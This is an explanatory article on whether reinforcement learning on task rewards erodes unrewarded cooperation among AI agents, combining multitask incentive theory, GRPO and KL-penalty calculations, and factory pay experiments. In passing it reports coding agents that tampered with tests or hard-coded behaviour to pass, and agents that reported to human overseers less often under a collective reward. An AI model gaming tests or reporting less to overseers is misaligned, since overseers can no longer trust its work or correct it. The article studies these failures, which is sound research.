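# Do AI agents trained on task rewards stop cooperating in ways that are not rewarded?

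## What unrewarded cooperation is and how agents are trained

Unrewarded cooperation is any act by an AI agent that helps another agent, a later worker or a human but adds nothing to the acting agent's reward. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers increasingly run agents in groups. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Developers also train the models behind these agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which behaviour followed by higher reward becomes more likely. If the reward counts only finished results, an agent gains nothing by leaving its work in a state that someone else can use, which raises the question of whether training makes agents less likely to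 do so.

Researchers have for decades measured a close counterpart to unrewarded cooperation in human workplaces, called organisational citizenship behaviour (OCB). In 1988 the management scholar Dennis Organ defined OCB as discretionary individual behaviour that the formal reward system does not directly or explicitly recognise and that, in aggregate, helps the organisation to function.

### Three agents and a human

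A small software project might have three agents. A coding agent fixes a bug, and its score depends on whether the fix passes the tests. A testing agent writes tests, and its score is the number of planted faults they catch. A release agent packages and deploys the fix, and it scores a point if the installation finishes without an error. A human engineer later takes over the code.

Four useful acts have no place in these scores:

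- The coding agent had two ways to fix the bug and took the slower one, because the faster one fails on old customer records. A two-line note on that design choice could save the engineer an afternoon.
- The testing agent skipped some tests that need a live database. A proper handoff message (a handoff passes work to another agent or person with what they need to continue) would tell the release agent which ones.
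- The testing agent asks whether an empty input should raise an error. The coding agent's answer can raise the testing agent's score but not its own.
- The release agent notices that last night's backup failed. Warning the human earns it nothing.

Separate scores of this kind exist in practice. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a testing agent and a repair agent, each with its own reward function. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) counts its coding agent's patch (a set of code changes) as correct only if every validation test passes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest version as a teaching example, a short program that runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or run out of time. A patch that passes gets the same score whether or not it comes with a careful design note.

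Developers know that an agent can pass tests without doing the work well. The KwaiKAT Team found that some successful runs relied on hard-coded behaviour or tampered with the tests, so it also rated runs on how the agent worked, including how well it checked the result, whether it followed the project's conventions and whether it was honest. Writing documentation might be rewarded under "conventions", but another criterion, keeping the patch small, could discourage it. Whether an act is unrewarded therefore depends on the particular training set-up.

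### Policies, rewards and updates

A policy is the learned rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation. A language model's actions are tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how RL trains such a model. Given a prompt x, the model produces tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, each drawn with a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The complete attempt y then receives one number, the reward r(x, y). An RL update adjusts the model's weights so that successful attempts become more probable.

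RL comes late in a model's training. The model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Everything after that is called post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, traces how the rewards used in RL came first from human preferences between answers, then from the preferences of AI judges, then from outcomes that a program can check, and then from long tasks with many tool calls. The checker may be a set of tests, a known answer or a theorem prover. For example, *CodeMidas* (2026) trains coding agents on test results alone, with no learned model of quality. Test results don't reflect whether an agent gave a helpful explanation, which a human rater could have noticed.

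Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, shows what happens to such an explanation during training. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i gets an "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. If four of eight attempts pass, with rewards of 1 and 0, then μ and σ are both 0.5. Every passing attempt has an advantage of +1 and every failing attempt −1. The update makes the tokens of passing attempts more likely and those of failing attempts less likely.

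*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes that all tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a design note written halfway through a passing run as much as the line that fixed the bug, and in a failing run it discourages the note as much as every other token. According to *RISE* (2026), the signal "cannot distinguish helpful reasoning steps from irrelevant or harmful ones". Agent tasks make this worse because the reward may arrive only after dozens of exchanges with the tools, a difficulty that *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes.

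If notes appear equally often in passing and failing runs, RL does not penalise them on average, because the updates for and against them cancel, leaving only chance drift. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) observes that behaviour common to successful and failed teams cancels out in the same way. If all attempts at a problem pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. RL removes notes systematically only if they are associated with lower reward, for example because they use up tokens that the fix needed, or if some other change in the policy removes them as a side effect.

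Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. In its usual form the training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the current policy, π_ref the starting one, KL a measure of how far apart their probabilities are, and β the size of the charge. This matters for unrewarded help because the penalty resists the loss of a habit to which the reward is indifferent. Some developers leave it out: in *ExecCritic* the testing agent trains with the coefficient set to zero.

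### Individual and team rewards

Each of the three agents in the example has an individual reward, which depends only on its own result. Their developers could instead give all three a team reward, a single number based on whether the release works. The two kinds of reward can also be mixed. *COSAC* (2026) gives a team of four models the reward α · r_ind + (1 − α) · r_cons, where r_ind is individual correctness and r_cons is correct agreement, and varies α from 0 to 1.

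A team reward gives the coding agent an incentive to answer the testing agent's question, but it also creates problems. Zhang lists free-riding as a main risk, since an agent that contributes little receives the same reward as the others. Another problem is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions, by which agent, produced a reward. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *MAS-OPD* that applying one success signal to every agent and every output doesn't identify which of them led to the success.

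Jha and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using teams of four copies of a small language model. In one task, each agent held a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. When every agent received the team's reward, trained teams succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, they succeeded 13% of the time. Sending a number helped only the sender's teammates, and during training more and more agents read the others' numbers before sending their own, with many eventually never sending theirs.

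The result was different in a second task, where agents searched a maze whose exit any one of them could reach alone. Individual rewards did about as well as the team reward, with no significant difference. Jha and colleagues explain that teammates' reports help each agent earn its own reward. That explains why reading reports is useful, but it explains less well why agents keep sending them, since a report helps only its readers. It may also matter that the maze agents were first fine-tuned on demonstrations that included messages, while the number agents were not. Sharing in the maze may partly be a habit that the individual reward gave agents no strong reason to drop. The experiment used small models and one training run per condition, so it can't settle this, though the first task's gap of 93% to 13% is hard to explain as noise in the evaluation.

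A team reward also doesn't cover everything that a team ought to do. Zarov and colleagues trained every agent in a group on one collective reward and found that the agents reported to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios. They suspect this happened because reporting was not rewarded, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. In the three-agent example, if the team is rewarded for a successful release, the agents earn nothing for helping the engineer who arrives on Monday unless the measure of success includes what happens that day.

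### What help costs and what comes back

Helpful acts differ in whether the helper gives anything up and whether the helper receives any reward through the team's result.

| | No reward reaches the helper | Some reward reaches the helper through the team |
|---|---|---|
| **Help is free** | Forwarding a test log to a teammate, under individual scores with no charge for messages | Forwarding the same log when all agents share a reward for a working release |
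| **Help has a cost** | Writing a design note on a tight token budget, under individual scores | Spending tokens on a teammate's question when the answer makes a working release more likely |

Cooperating usually takes tokens or time. Jha and colleagues penalize token use even in their team reward. A successful team scores 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of its token allowance that it used, so a team that used half its allowance scores 0.875. A message therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty for its tokens.

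Agents face a social dilemma when helping others takes more from them than they get back. Each gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard model is the public goods game, in which players keep their money or put it into a pool. The pool is multiplied and divided equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing. With four players and a multiplier of 2, each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player, so the contributor loses half a unit while the group as a whole gains one. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this game, among others, to test language models. Writing a design note has much the same structure, except that the author may get nothing back.

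An agent can sometimes help others without gaining or losing anything itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies this case in an environment where each agent's payoff R_i counts only the tasks that agent submits, while its instructions are to maximise the group's total, W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N. Sending a teammate a needed piece of information can raise W and does not change the sender's R_i, so a purely selfish agent would have no reason to send it or to refuse. If agents with these instructions still withhold information, a conflict of interest cannot explain it. Real messages take up tokens and attention, which Yadav and colleagues deliberately did not count, so help that takes nothing from the helper is rare outside such an environment.

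### Four meanings of "losing" cooperation

If the engineer finds that the coding agent has left no design notes, there are at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own test.

Training may have led the model to write fewer notes than it did before RL. Testing this requires comparing checkpoints of the same model, which are copies saved at different points in training, on the same tasks with the same instructions. The comparison may also show that notes held steady or became more common. Comparing two companies' products isn't enough, because they differ in far more than their rewards. Even a clear drop between checkpoints would show only that something in training caused it, which may not be the reward. A stronger experiment would train another copy of the model on the same tasks, for the same number of updates, with a different reward.

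Liu and colleagues offer a good model of such a comparison. They tested seven families of language models at three stages: after text prediction, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. This can show at which stage a change appears. However, the last stage includes several methods, some based on human preferences, so a fall in cooperation at that stage may not be caused by task rewards. When copies of one model play each other, changing the checkpoint also changes the partners as well as the player, so the researchers also gave different checkpoints the same records of past play and compared their next moves.

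A model that never wrote notes can't stop writing them. Showing that a model never learned to cooperate requires the starting checkpoint and, ideally, a training run that rewards the cooperative act, to show that the model could have learned it. The number task of Jha and colleagues provides most of this evidence. Early in training with the team reward, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on one broadcast from each agent, which shows that sharing could be learned. In the same experiment, agents trained with individual rewards failed to learn this and also gave up some of the sharing they already did.

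An agent may also lack the skill to cooperate, so it helps badly or never works out what its teammate needs. Yadav and colleagues separate skill from willingness by automating one side of the exchange. When software makes every request for information, poor results suggest that the agents aren't answering. When software answers every request truthfully, poor results suggest that they aren't asking for the right things or submitting finished work. Counting messages would not be enough, because a handoff can take place and still fail. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) describes how context gets lost when one agent summarizes its work for the next, and how agents then treat the summary as authoritative.

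Finally, the motive itself may weaken. Psychologists and economists call it crowding out when a reward weakens a person's existing motive for acting. It is doubtful how far this idea applies to language models. *Workerville* (2026), which examines agents through theories of workplace behaviour, cautions that current agents do not have these mechanisms in the human psychological sense, and that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. Researchers can measure how much people help before, during and after a period of payment, but stopping the reward does not change a trained model, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it again. The nearest equivalent is to test the model before and after training on tasks unlike the training tasks, where helping has no downside for the agent and does not compete with a score. If the model helped less after training even on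 these tasks, its policy would have changed in a way that reaches beyond the trade-offs of the training tasks, whether or not that change is best described as a loss of motive.

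## What theory predicts when only some work is rewarded

A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get higher scores but less of what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the debate over such pay to introduce a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Much of its logic also applies to AI agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL), but some of the predictions change because these agents already have habits when RL begins.

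### The multitask model

The worker divides effort among tasks at a personal cost. The employer sees only noisy measures of what the effort produced, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure. The worker chooses the efforts that maximize expected pay minus this cost.

An agent puts less effort into an unrewarded task when more work on the rewarded task makes each further hour on the unrewarded one harder. Tasks can also support each other. If drilling grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing, rewarding teachers for grammar drills leads them to do more of both.

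A small case shows how this works. An agent chooses an amount t₁ of paid effort and an amount t₂ of helping. It receives s for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂, and its cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂ − m·t₂.

The squared terms make each further unit of effort costlier than the last. The number k measures how strongly the two activities compete, and m is the agent's taste for helping, the benefit it gets from helping as such. At the best choice, one more unit of either activity brings in exactly what it costs, so s = t₁ + k·t₂ and m = t₂ + k·t₁. Solving for helping gives

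t₂ = (m − k·s) / (1 − k²),

provided neither activity falls below zero. With m = 1, the results are:

| Pay rate s | Paid effort, k = 0.5 | Helping, k = 0.5 | Helping, k = 0 | Helping, k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

With k = 0.5, raising the pay rate from 0.5 to 2 ends helping, even though the agent's taste for helping, m, stays at 1. This is effort substitution, in which the agent shifts effort from helping to paid work. With k = 0, the pay rate doesn't affect helping, and with a negative k, raising the pay rate increases helping.

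Crowding out lowers m itself. If payment cut m from 1 to 0.5, helping would halve even at k = 0, where nothing competes with it. Substitution and crowding out can look identical while the payment lasts. When it stops, helping returns to 1 if m is intact but stays at 0.5 if m has fallen. Field experiments with paid workers have tested for substitution, and separate experiments test whether payment lowers m.

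An employer who values helping should pay less for the measured task when the two compete. If the agent is indifferent to risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution for the best pay rate reduces here to s = B₁ − k·B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a unit of paid effort and a unit of helping. If these are 2 and 1, and k is 0.5, the best rate is 1.5. The agent then still provides a third of a unit of helping, but it would provide none if the employer paid the full 2.

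In the extreme case, both tasks draw on the same limited attention, and any payment for one task draws all attention away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. If attention to detail is essential and nobody can measure it, the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result assumes the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus. They also give a warning that fits teams of AI agents well. They call it "dangerous" to reward individual projects when people split their time between those projects and team production, and nobody can easily assess individual contributions to the team.

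### Applying the model to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. In their model, an agent's work has many dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has finite computation to divide among them all. The agent behaves as if it gave an evaluated dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one the weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is how much the developer values the dimension, r is how much the reward counts it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts less effort into the unevaluated dimensions than the developer would want.

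The size of the shortfall depends heavily on λ. Suppose the developer values working code and documentation equally (w = 1 for each), but the reward counts only the code (r = 1). If quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal split of effort is half and half. With λ = 0.5, documentation gets 20% of the effort, and with λ = 0.9 it gets about 1%. The weight left on documentation, (1 − λ)w, plays the same role as m in the small case above.

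The theorem compares the trained agent with an ideal one, so it does not prove that training removes cooperation. An agent that wrote no documentation before RL and a little afterwards would still satisfy it. The theorem also assumes a shared budget, which makes every dimension compete with every other and so rules out k = 0. That assumption is reasonable for a long design document but much less so for a one-line warning in an agent's final message.

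Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has, because tools interact in pairs. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the evaluated share of dimensions shrinks towards zero. Handoffs between agents might multiply in the same way, since the number of pairs of agents does. But the argument assumes that each dimension needs its own spending on evaluation, whereas a single end-to-end test of a release can depend on dozens of handoffs.

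### Starting habits and the KL penalty

The KL penalty, which charges a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, makes it possible to calculate how much of a habit survives training. For a given prompt, the objective adds up π(y)·r(y) − β·π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over all possible attempts y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, and the best policy satisfies

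log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant.

Each attempt's new probability is therefore its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaled. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to control theory and to statistical physics, where it is known as the Boltzmann distribution.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two attempts by dividing the probability of one by that of the other, which removes the constant. The ratio equals the starting ratio times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). If a helpful act lowers the reward by c and changes nothing else about the result, training multiplies the odds of the act by exp(−c/β).

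Suppose the coding agent documents its fix in 60% of runs before training, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and writing a note lowers its reward by 0.02. The token penalty that Jha and colleagues used would subtract this amount for a note that used 8% of the agent's token allowance. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, so the agent documents its fix in about 55% of runs. At β = 0.01, the multiplier is exp(−2), or 0.14, and the rate falls to about 17%.

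A small reward for the helper can reverse this. If the note raises the team's result by 0.1 and the coding agent receives a third of that increase, the agent's net gain is about 0.013.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting costs nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Documenting costs 0.02 | 55% | 17% |
| Documenting costs 0.02 and returns a third of a 0.1 team gain | 63% | 85% |

A weak KL penalty amplifies the net incentive, whether it favors writing the note or discourages it. If team members split the gain, each member's share shrinks as the team grows. In a team of ten, the note's author would receive 0.01, half the reward it gives up by writing the note, and at β = 0.01 the rate of note-writing would drop to about 36%. These predictions assume that training can trace the team's gain back to the note, but simulated learning agents often fail at such credit assignment.

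These percentages describe the policy that training moves toward, and a real run may stop well before reaching it. Jia and colleagues say the same of their own illustration, where β is 0.001 and a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³⁴. At that β, the optimal agent in the documentation example would document about three runs in a billion.

Without a KL penalty, if documenting reduces reward even slightly, the best policy never documents, and how far the odds of documenting fall depends on how long training continues. An idealised update lowers the log odds by the difference in advantage divided by a constant τ, which reflects the step size. With τ = 1 and a difference of 0.02, a hundred updates would multiply the odds by exp(−2), the same shift as at the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.01. Further updates would keep lowering them.

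### Acts that change no reward

If c is zero, the odds formula predicts that the odds of the act stay the same as in the starting model. This holds even as β approaches zero. Jia and colleagues note that, in that limit, attempts tied for the highest reward keep their relative weights from the starting model. In practice, the odds can still drift or change as a side effect of something else.

Drift comes from small samples. Among eight attempts, those with notes may happen to be the ones that passed, and the update then favours notes even though they didn't help. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes such training as steady movement towards better actions plus random noise that grows with the variance of the rewards. Over many updates, the noise can change a habit a lot, but it is as likely to strengthen the habit as to weaken it.

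Training can make an unrewarded behaviour more or less common, depending on how common it already is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies a simplified learner that gives each possible outcome a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Under plain gradient ascent on expected reward, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one therefore gains on the rarer one. For example, if 30% of runs pass with a note, 20% pass without one and 50% fail, both kinds of passing run have an advantage of 0.5, and the rate is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 in favour of notes. If the 30% and 20% were swapped, notes would lose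 ground at the same rate. The effect weakens as failures become rare, because the advantage of a passing run shrinks. In the paper's experiment on a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarded regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them.

Experiments with random rewards suggest that training may also strengthen behaviours that were already common, even when they are not rewarded. A random reward carries no information about any behaviour, yet *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reviews work in which random rewards improved the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math, with less consistent benefits in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses research that attributes the improvement to clipping, a rule in GRPO that weakens the incentive for large changes in a token's probability and may favour responses that were already likely. Other researchers instead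 suspect that the model had memorised the test problems. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that under random rewards, clipping made the output of a broad set of models more predictable. If the same holds for agents at work, an agent that already documents most of its fixes could document even more of them without being rewarded for it, while one that documents only a few could stop.

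### How GRPO can magnify a small cost

GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of attempts, so a small difference in reward can have a large effect on training. Suppose all eight attempts at fixing a bug succeed, but the four that documented the fix score 0.98 and the other four score 1.00. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the scaled advantages are −1 and +1. Failure and success get these same advantages when four of eight attempts fail, so the update discourages a documented success as strongly as it would discourage a broken fix.

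The size of the penalty for a note does not affect these advantages, because the standard deviation scales with it. If the penalty were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the advantages would still be −1 and +1. On a harder bug, where half the attempts fail whether or not they include a note, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a penalty of 0.02 separates the advantages by only 0.04. The pressure against notes is therefore fifty times stronger on the bug that the agent has already mastered. In the idealised update with τ = 1, one group of eight successes moves the odds as far as a hundred unscaled updates would.

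Small penalties of this kind are common, because developers often penalize length to stop models from writing too much. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a length penalty is simply added to the task reward, it affects the scaled advantage even when the attempts earn nearly the same task reward. The paper also compares several existing methods after 800 training steps. Without a length penalty, a model scored 87.2 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and used 5,788 tokens on average. A penalty with a weight of 0.01, applied to correct answers according to their length relative to the group, cut the average to 1,349 tokens and the score to 76.0. On the harder AIME24 problems, the same penalty left the score about level, at 41.4 against 41.0, and the answers shrank much less. This fits the prediction that small penalties have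 the most effect on tasks a model has mastered, although the paper measured reasoning, not notes to a colleague. If a length penalty can remove reasoning that the model needs for its own score, it could surely also remove sentences that only someone else needs.

Other experiments suggest that this magnification can occur but doesn't always. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without the division by the standard deviation. With a noisy, finely graded reward, removing the division raised a model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. With rewards of 0 or 1 for mathematics, removing it made little difference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender in which a suggestion that matched one of 40 people could receive the same advantage as one that matched all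 40. One training run with this scaling diverged, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled for length, so they call the problem a worst case.

Whether the eight successful attempts push the model strongly therefore depends on the algorithm. The variant Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), doesn't divide by the standard deviation and would give advantages of −0.01 and +0.01. Another, DAPO, drops groups in which every attempt is correct, so if it checks correctness before making the deduction for notes, the model would learn nothing about notes from these eight attempts. Reward budgeting, which Jia and colleagues propose, divides a fixed total among the attempts in proportion to how far each one's reward exceeds the lowest. It would give advantages of −0.125 and +0.125. These are smaller than GRPO's, but the gap between them is still far larger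 than the actual difference in reward.

### Attributes left out of an objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the most pessimistic prediction. In its model, a human values several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value.

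The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final state still had some documentation above the minimum. The robot could cut it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its objective. That would raise its score, so the supposed final state was not the best one.

The theorem assumes that increasing any attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, and that the objective always rewards further increases in the attributes it includes. It also assumes that the robot optimises completely and does not value the missing attributes for their own sake. In the multitask model, these assumptions mean that the tasks compete and m is zero.

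In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the human's overall utility can fall below any given level if at least one missing attribute can sink low enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The human values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The ideal is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each included attribute and a total of about 14. The floor at zero limits the human's loss to about 6. The amount of documentation an agent writes can't fall below zero either, but the damage from an unreported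 backup failure may have no obvious limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this loss. One is to require the robot to leave the missing attributes unchanged while it improves the others. The other is for a human to keep revising the objective, which can work if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react.

### Why RL may stay close to the starting model

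Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason to doubt that real training optimises so completely. They prove that on-policy RL, in which a model learns from its own attempts, converges to the successful policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one, given a reward of 0 or 1 and some technical conditions. This holds even without a KL penalty. If the family of possible policies is broad enough, the result is the policy you would get by sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures.

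Training removes the runs that failed but doesn't penalize notes in the rest, so the coding agent would mostly keep writing them. If 60% of its successful runs included a note before training, 60% still would afterwards. Most notes would survive even if writing them made a run less likely to pass. Suppose 60% of all runs include a note, and half of those pass, compared with 70% of the runs without one. Then 30% of all runs are successes with a note and 28% are successes without one, so after training the agent would include a note with about 52% of its fixes.

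This result conflicts with the one from Sinha and colleagues, in which the more common of two equally good outcomes keeps gaining. In the coding agent example, 30% of runs pass with a note and 20% pass without one. The theorem in *RL's Razor* implies that notes settle at 60% of runs, while the equation from Sinha and colleagues implies that they rise above 60%. The proofs idealise the training update differently: *RL's Razor* treats each step as a reweighting of the model's whole distribution, while Sinha and colleagues follow the gradient on each outcome's score. Training a large language model matches neither exactly, so only measurement can show which predicts it better.

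Shenfeld and colleagues measured a related effect, how much models forget when they are trained on a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using a simple success reward and no KL penalty. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while the fine-tuned models lost old abilities for similar gains. Models forgot more when they had moved further from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Training on the model's own attempts made the difference, since a version that learned only from its successful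 attempts behaved much like GRPO.

These results are only weak evidence about cooperation. The benchmarks measured abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code, and a model can stop writing notes even if it can still write good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether the pattern holds at the scale of the most advanced models. Their theorem covers only rewards of 0 or 1. If writing a note lowers a successful run's score to 0.98, runs with notes no longer count as fully successful, and the closest optimal policy never writes notes.

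### Which assumptions decide

The pessimistic and optimistic results differ mainly in whether they assume that helping lowers the helper's reward. If it does, how much of the habit survives depends on the strength of the KL penalty, the length of training and the scaling of rewards. If it doesn't, the reward doesn't push against helping, and the outcome depends on drift and on whether updates favour behaviour that is already common. If helping gains the helper more reward than it loses, theory predicts that training will strengthen the habit.

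Theory predicts different outcomes for the unrewarded acts in the three-agent project. The coding agent should keep writing its design note if its reward depends only on the tests and long outputs aren't penalized. A length penalty would put the note at risk, most of all on easy bugs. Much the same applies to answering the testing agent's question under individual rewards, but a team reward could make answers more common if better tests lead to a better release. Writing the handoff message about skipped tests may help the testing agent keep track of its own work, in which case k is negative and RL could make such messages more common.

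The theory is least useful for predicting whether the release agent will warn about the failed backup. If no backup ever fails during training, the agent never gives this warning, so rewards can't directly encourage or discourage it. Whether the agent gives the warning after training then depends on how changes learned on other tasks carry over to this one, which none of these models describes.

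## What happens to helping when workers are paid for output

Paying workers for output resembles training language models on test results, so studies of those workers are the closest direct evidence on how such rewards affect the rest of a job. A few studies assigned pay schemes at random. Most of the others compared employees already working under different schemes, which makes it harder to tell what the pay itself changed.

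### Unmeasured quality in Chinese factories

The multitask model predicts that workers who earn more for one task will neglect others that compete with it for effort. Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015) with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packaging clocks and alarm devices. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of it and did not record who had made a faulty unit. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit in secret.

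After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a bonus for each unit they produced above an hourly target, while the other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Defects remained rare, with the raw average rising from 1.2% of possible defects with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus. That is a smaller increase than 72.4%, but the raw averages pool very different jobs, so they don't accurately reflect how much each worker changed.

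The loss of quality came from workers whose normal pay was a fixed hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned piece rates (a fixed amount per unit) produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues (2018) report the same split in the published version. This is probably because piece-rate workers were already close to their top speed, so the bonus could shift little more of their effort from quality to output. However, the factories had chosen the base pay themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

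Whether the employer can see the unrewarded part of the job also seems to matter. Two of the same researchers had earlier offered quantity bonuses at one of these factories for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality.

### A co-worker who asks for help

The factory experiment is only indirect evidence about helping, because careful packaging benefits a customer the worker never meets. Wright, George and colleagues (1993), in *Productivity and Extra-Role Behavior*, measured helping directly. They had 154 people process orders for 20 minutes with an easy, moderate or difficult goal, and paid them either a flat rate or a bonus for reaching the goal. During the task, an assistant posing as a co-worker tried to get their help. Participants with higher goals performed better, but those with difficult goals and a bonus helped least.

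The participants also rated how committed they were to their goals. Wright (1994), in *Goal Setting and Monetary Incentives*, reports that people with little commitment helped fairly often, as did highly committed people on a flat rate. Highly committed people helped much less when a bonus depended on the goal. The researchers did not assign commitment, so this last pattern could partly reflect the kind of person who commits to a goal. The setting also lacked most of the usual reasons for helping a colleague, such as the chance of needing a favour next week.

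A bonus for reaching a goal can discourage helping more than a piece rate does. Someone just short of the goal may lose the entire bonus by stopping for two minutes to help, whereas a piece-rate worker loses only two minutes' earnings. But someone who has already reached the goal, or has no hope of reaching it, loses nothing by helping.

### Piece rates, promotions and shared pay

Economists expect different pay schemes to affect helping differently. In a working version of *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1993) modelled a worker who divides effort between individual work and helping a colleague. The cost of effort has the same form as in the small multitask example, where k measures how strongly the two activities compete. The table shows how much helping changes for each extra unit of incentive, assuming that the worker does some of both and that the colleague gets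 all the credit for the help.

| Incentive | Change in helping, k = 0 | Change in helping, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate for own output | 0 | −0.67 |
| Promotion for the better performer | −1 | −2 |
| Share of the pair's total output | +1 | +0.67 |

A piece rate discourages helping only if helping competes with paid work. A promotion contest discourages helping even when it doesn't compete with paid work (k = 0), because the help makes a rival look better. Under a sharing scheme, the helper earns part of whatever the help produces. The size of the promotion effect depends on how noisy the performance ratings are, so only its direction can be compared with the effects of the other two schemes.

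Drago and Garvey tested these predictions with survey answers from 723 Australian employees in 82 workgroups. They measured helping by asking how often fellow workers refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery, and 405 people answered "never". To estimate the promotion prize in each group, they calculated how far some members' earnings exceeded what their schooling, job tenure and similar characteristics would predict.

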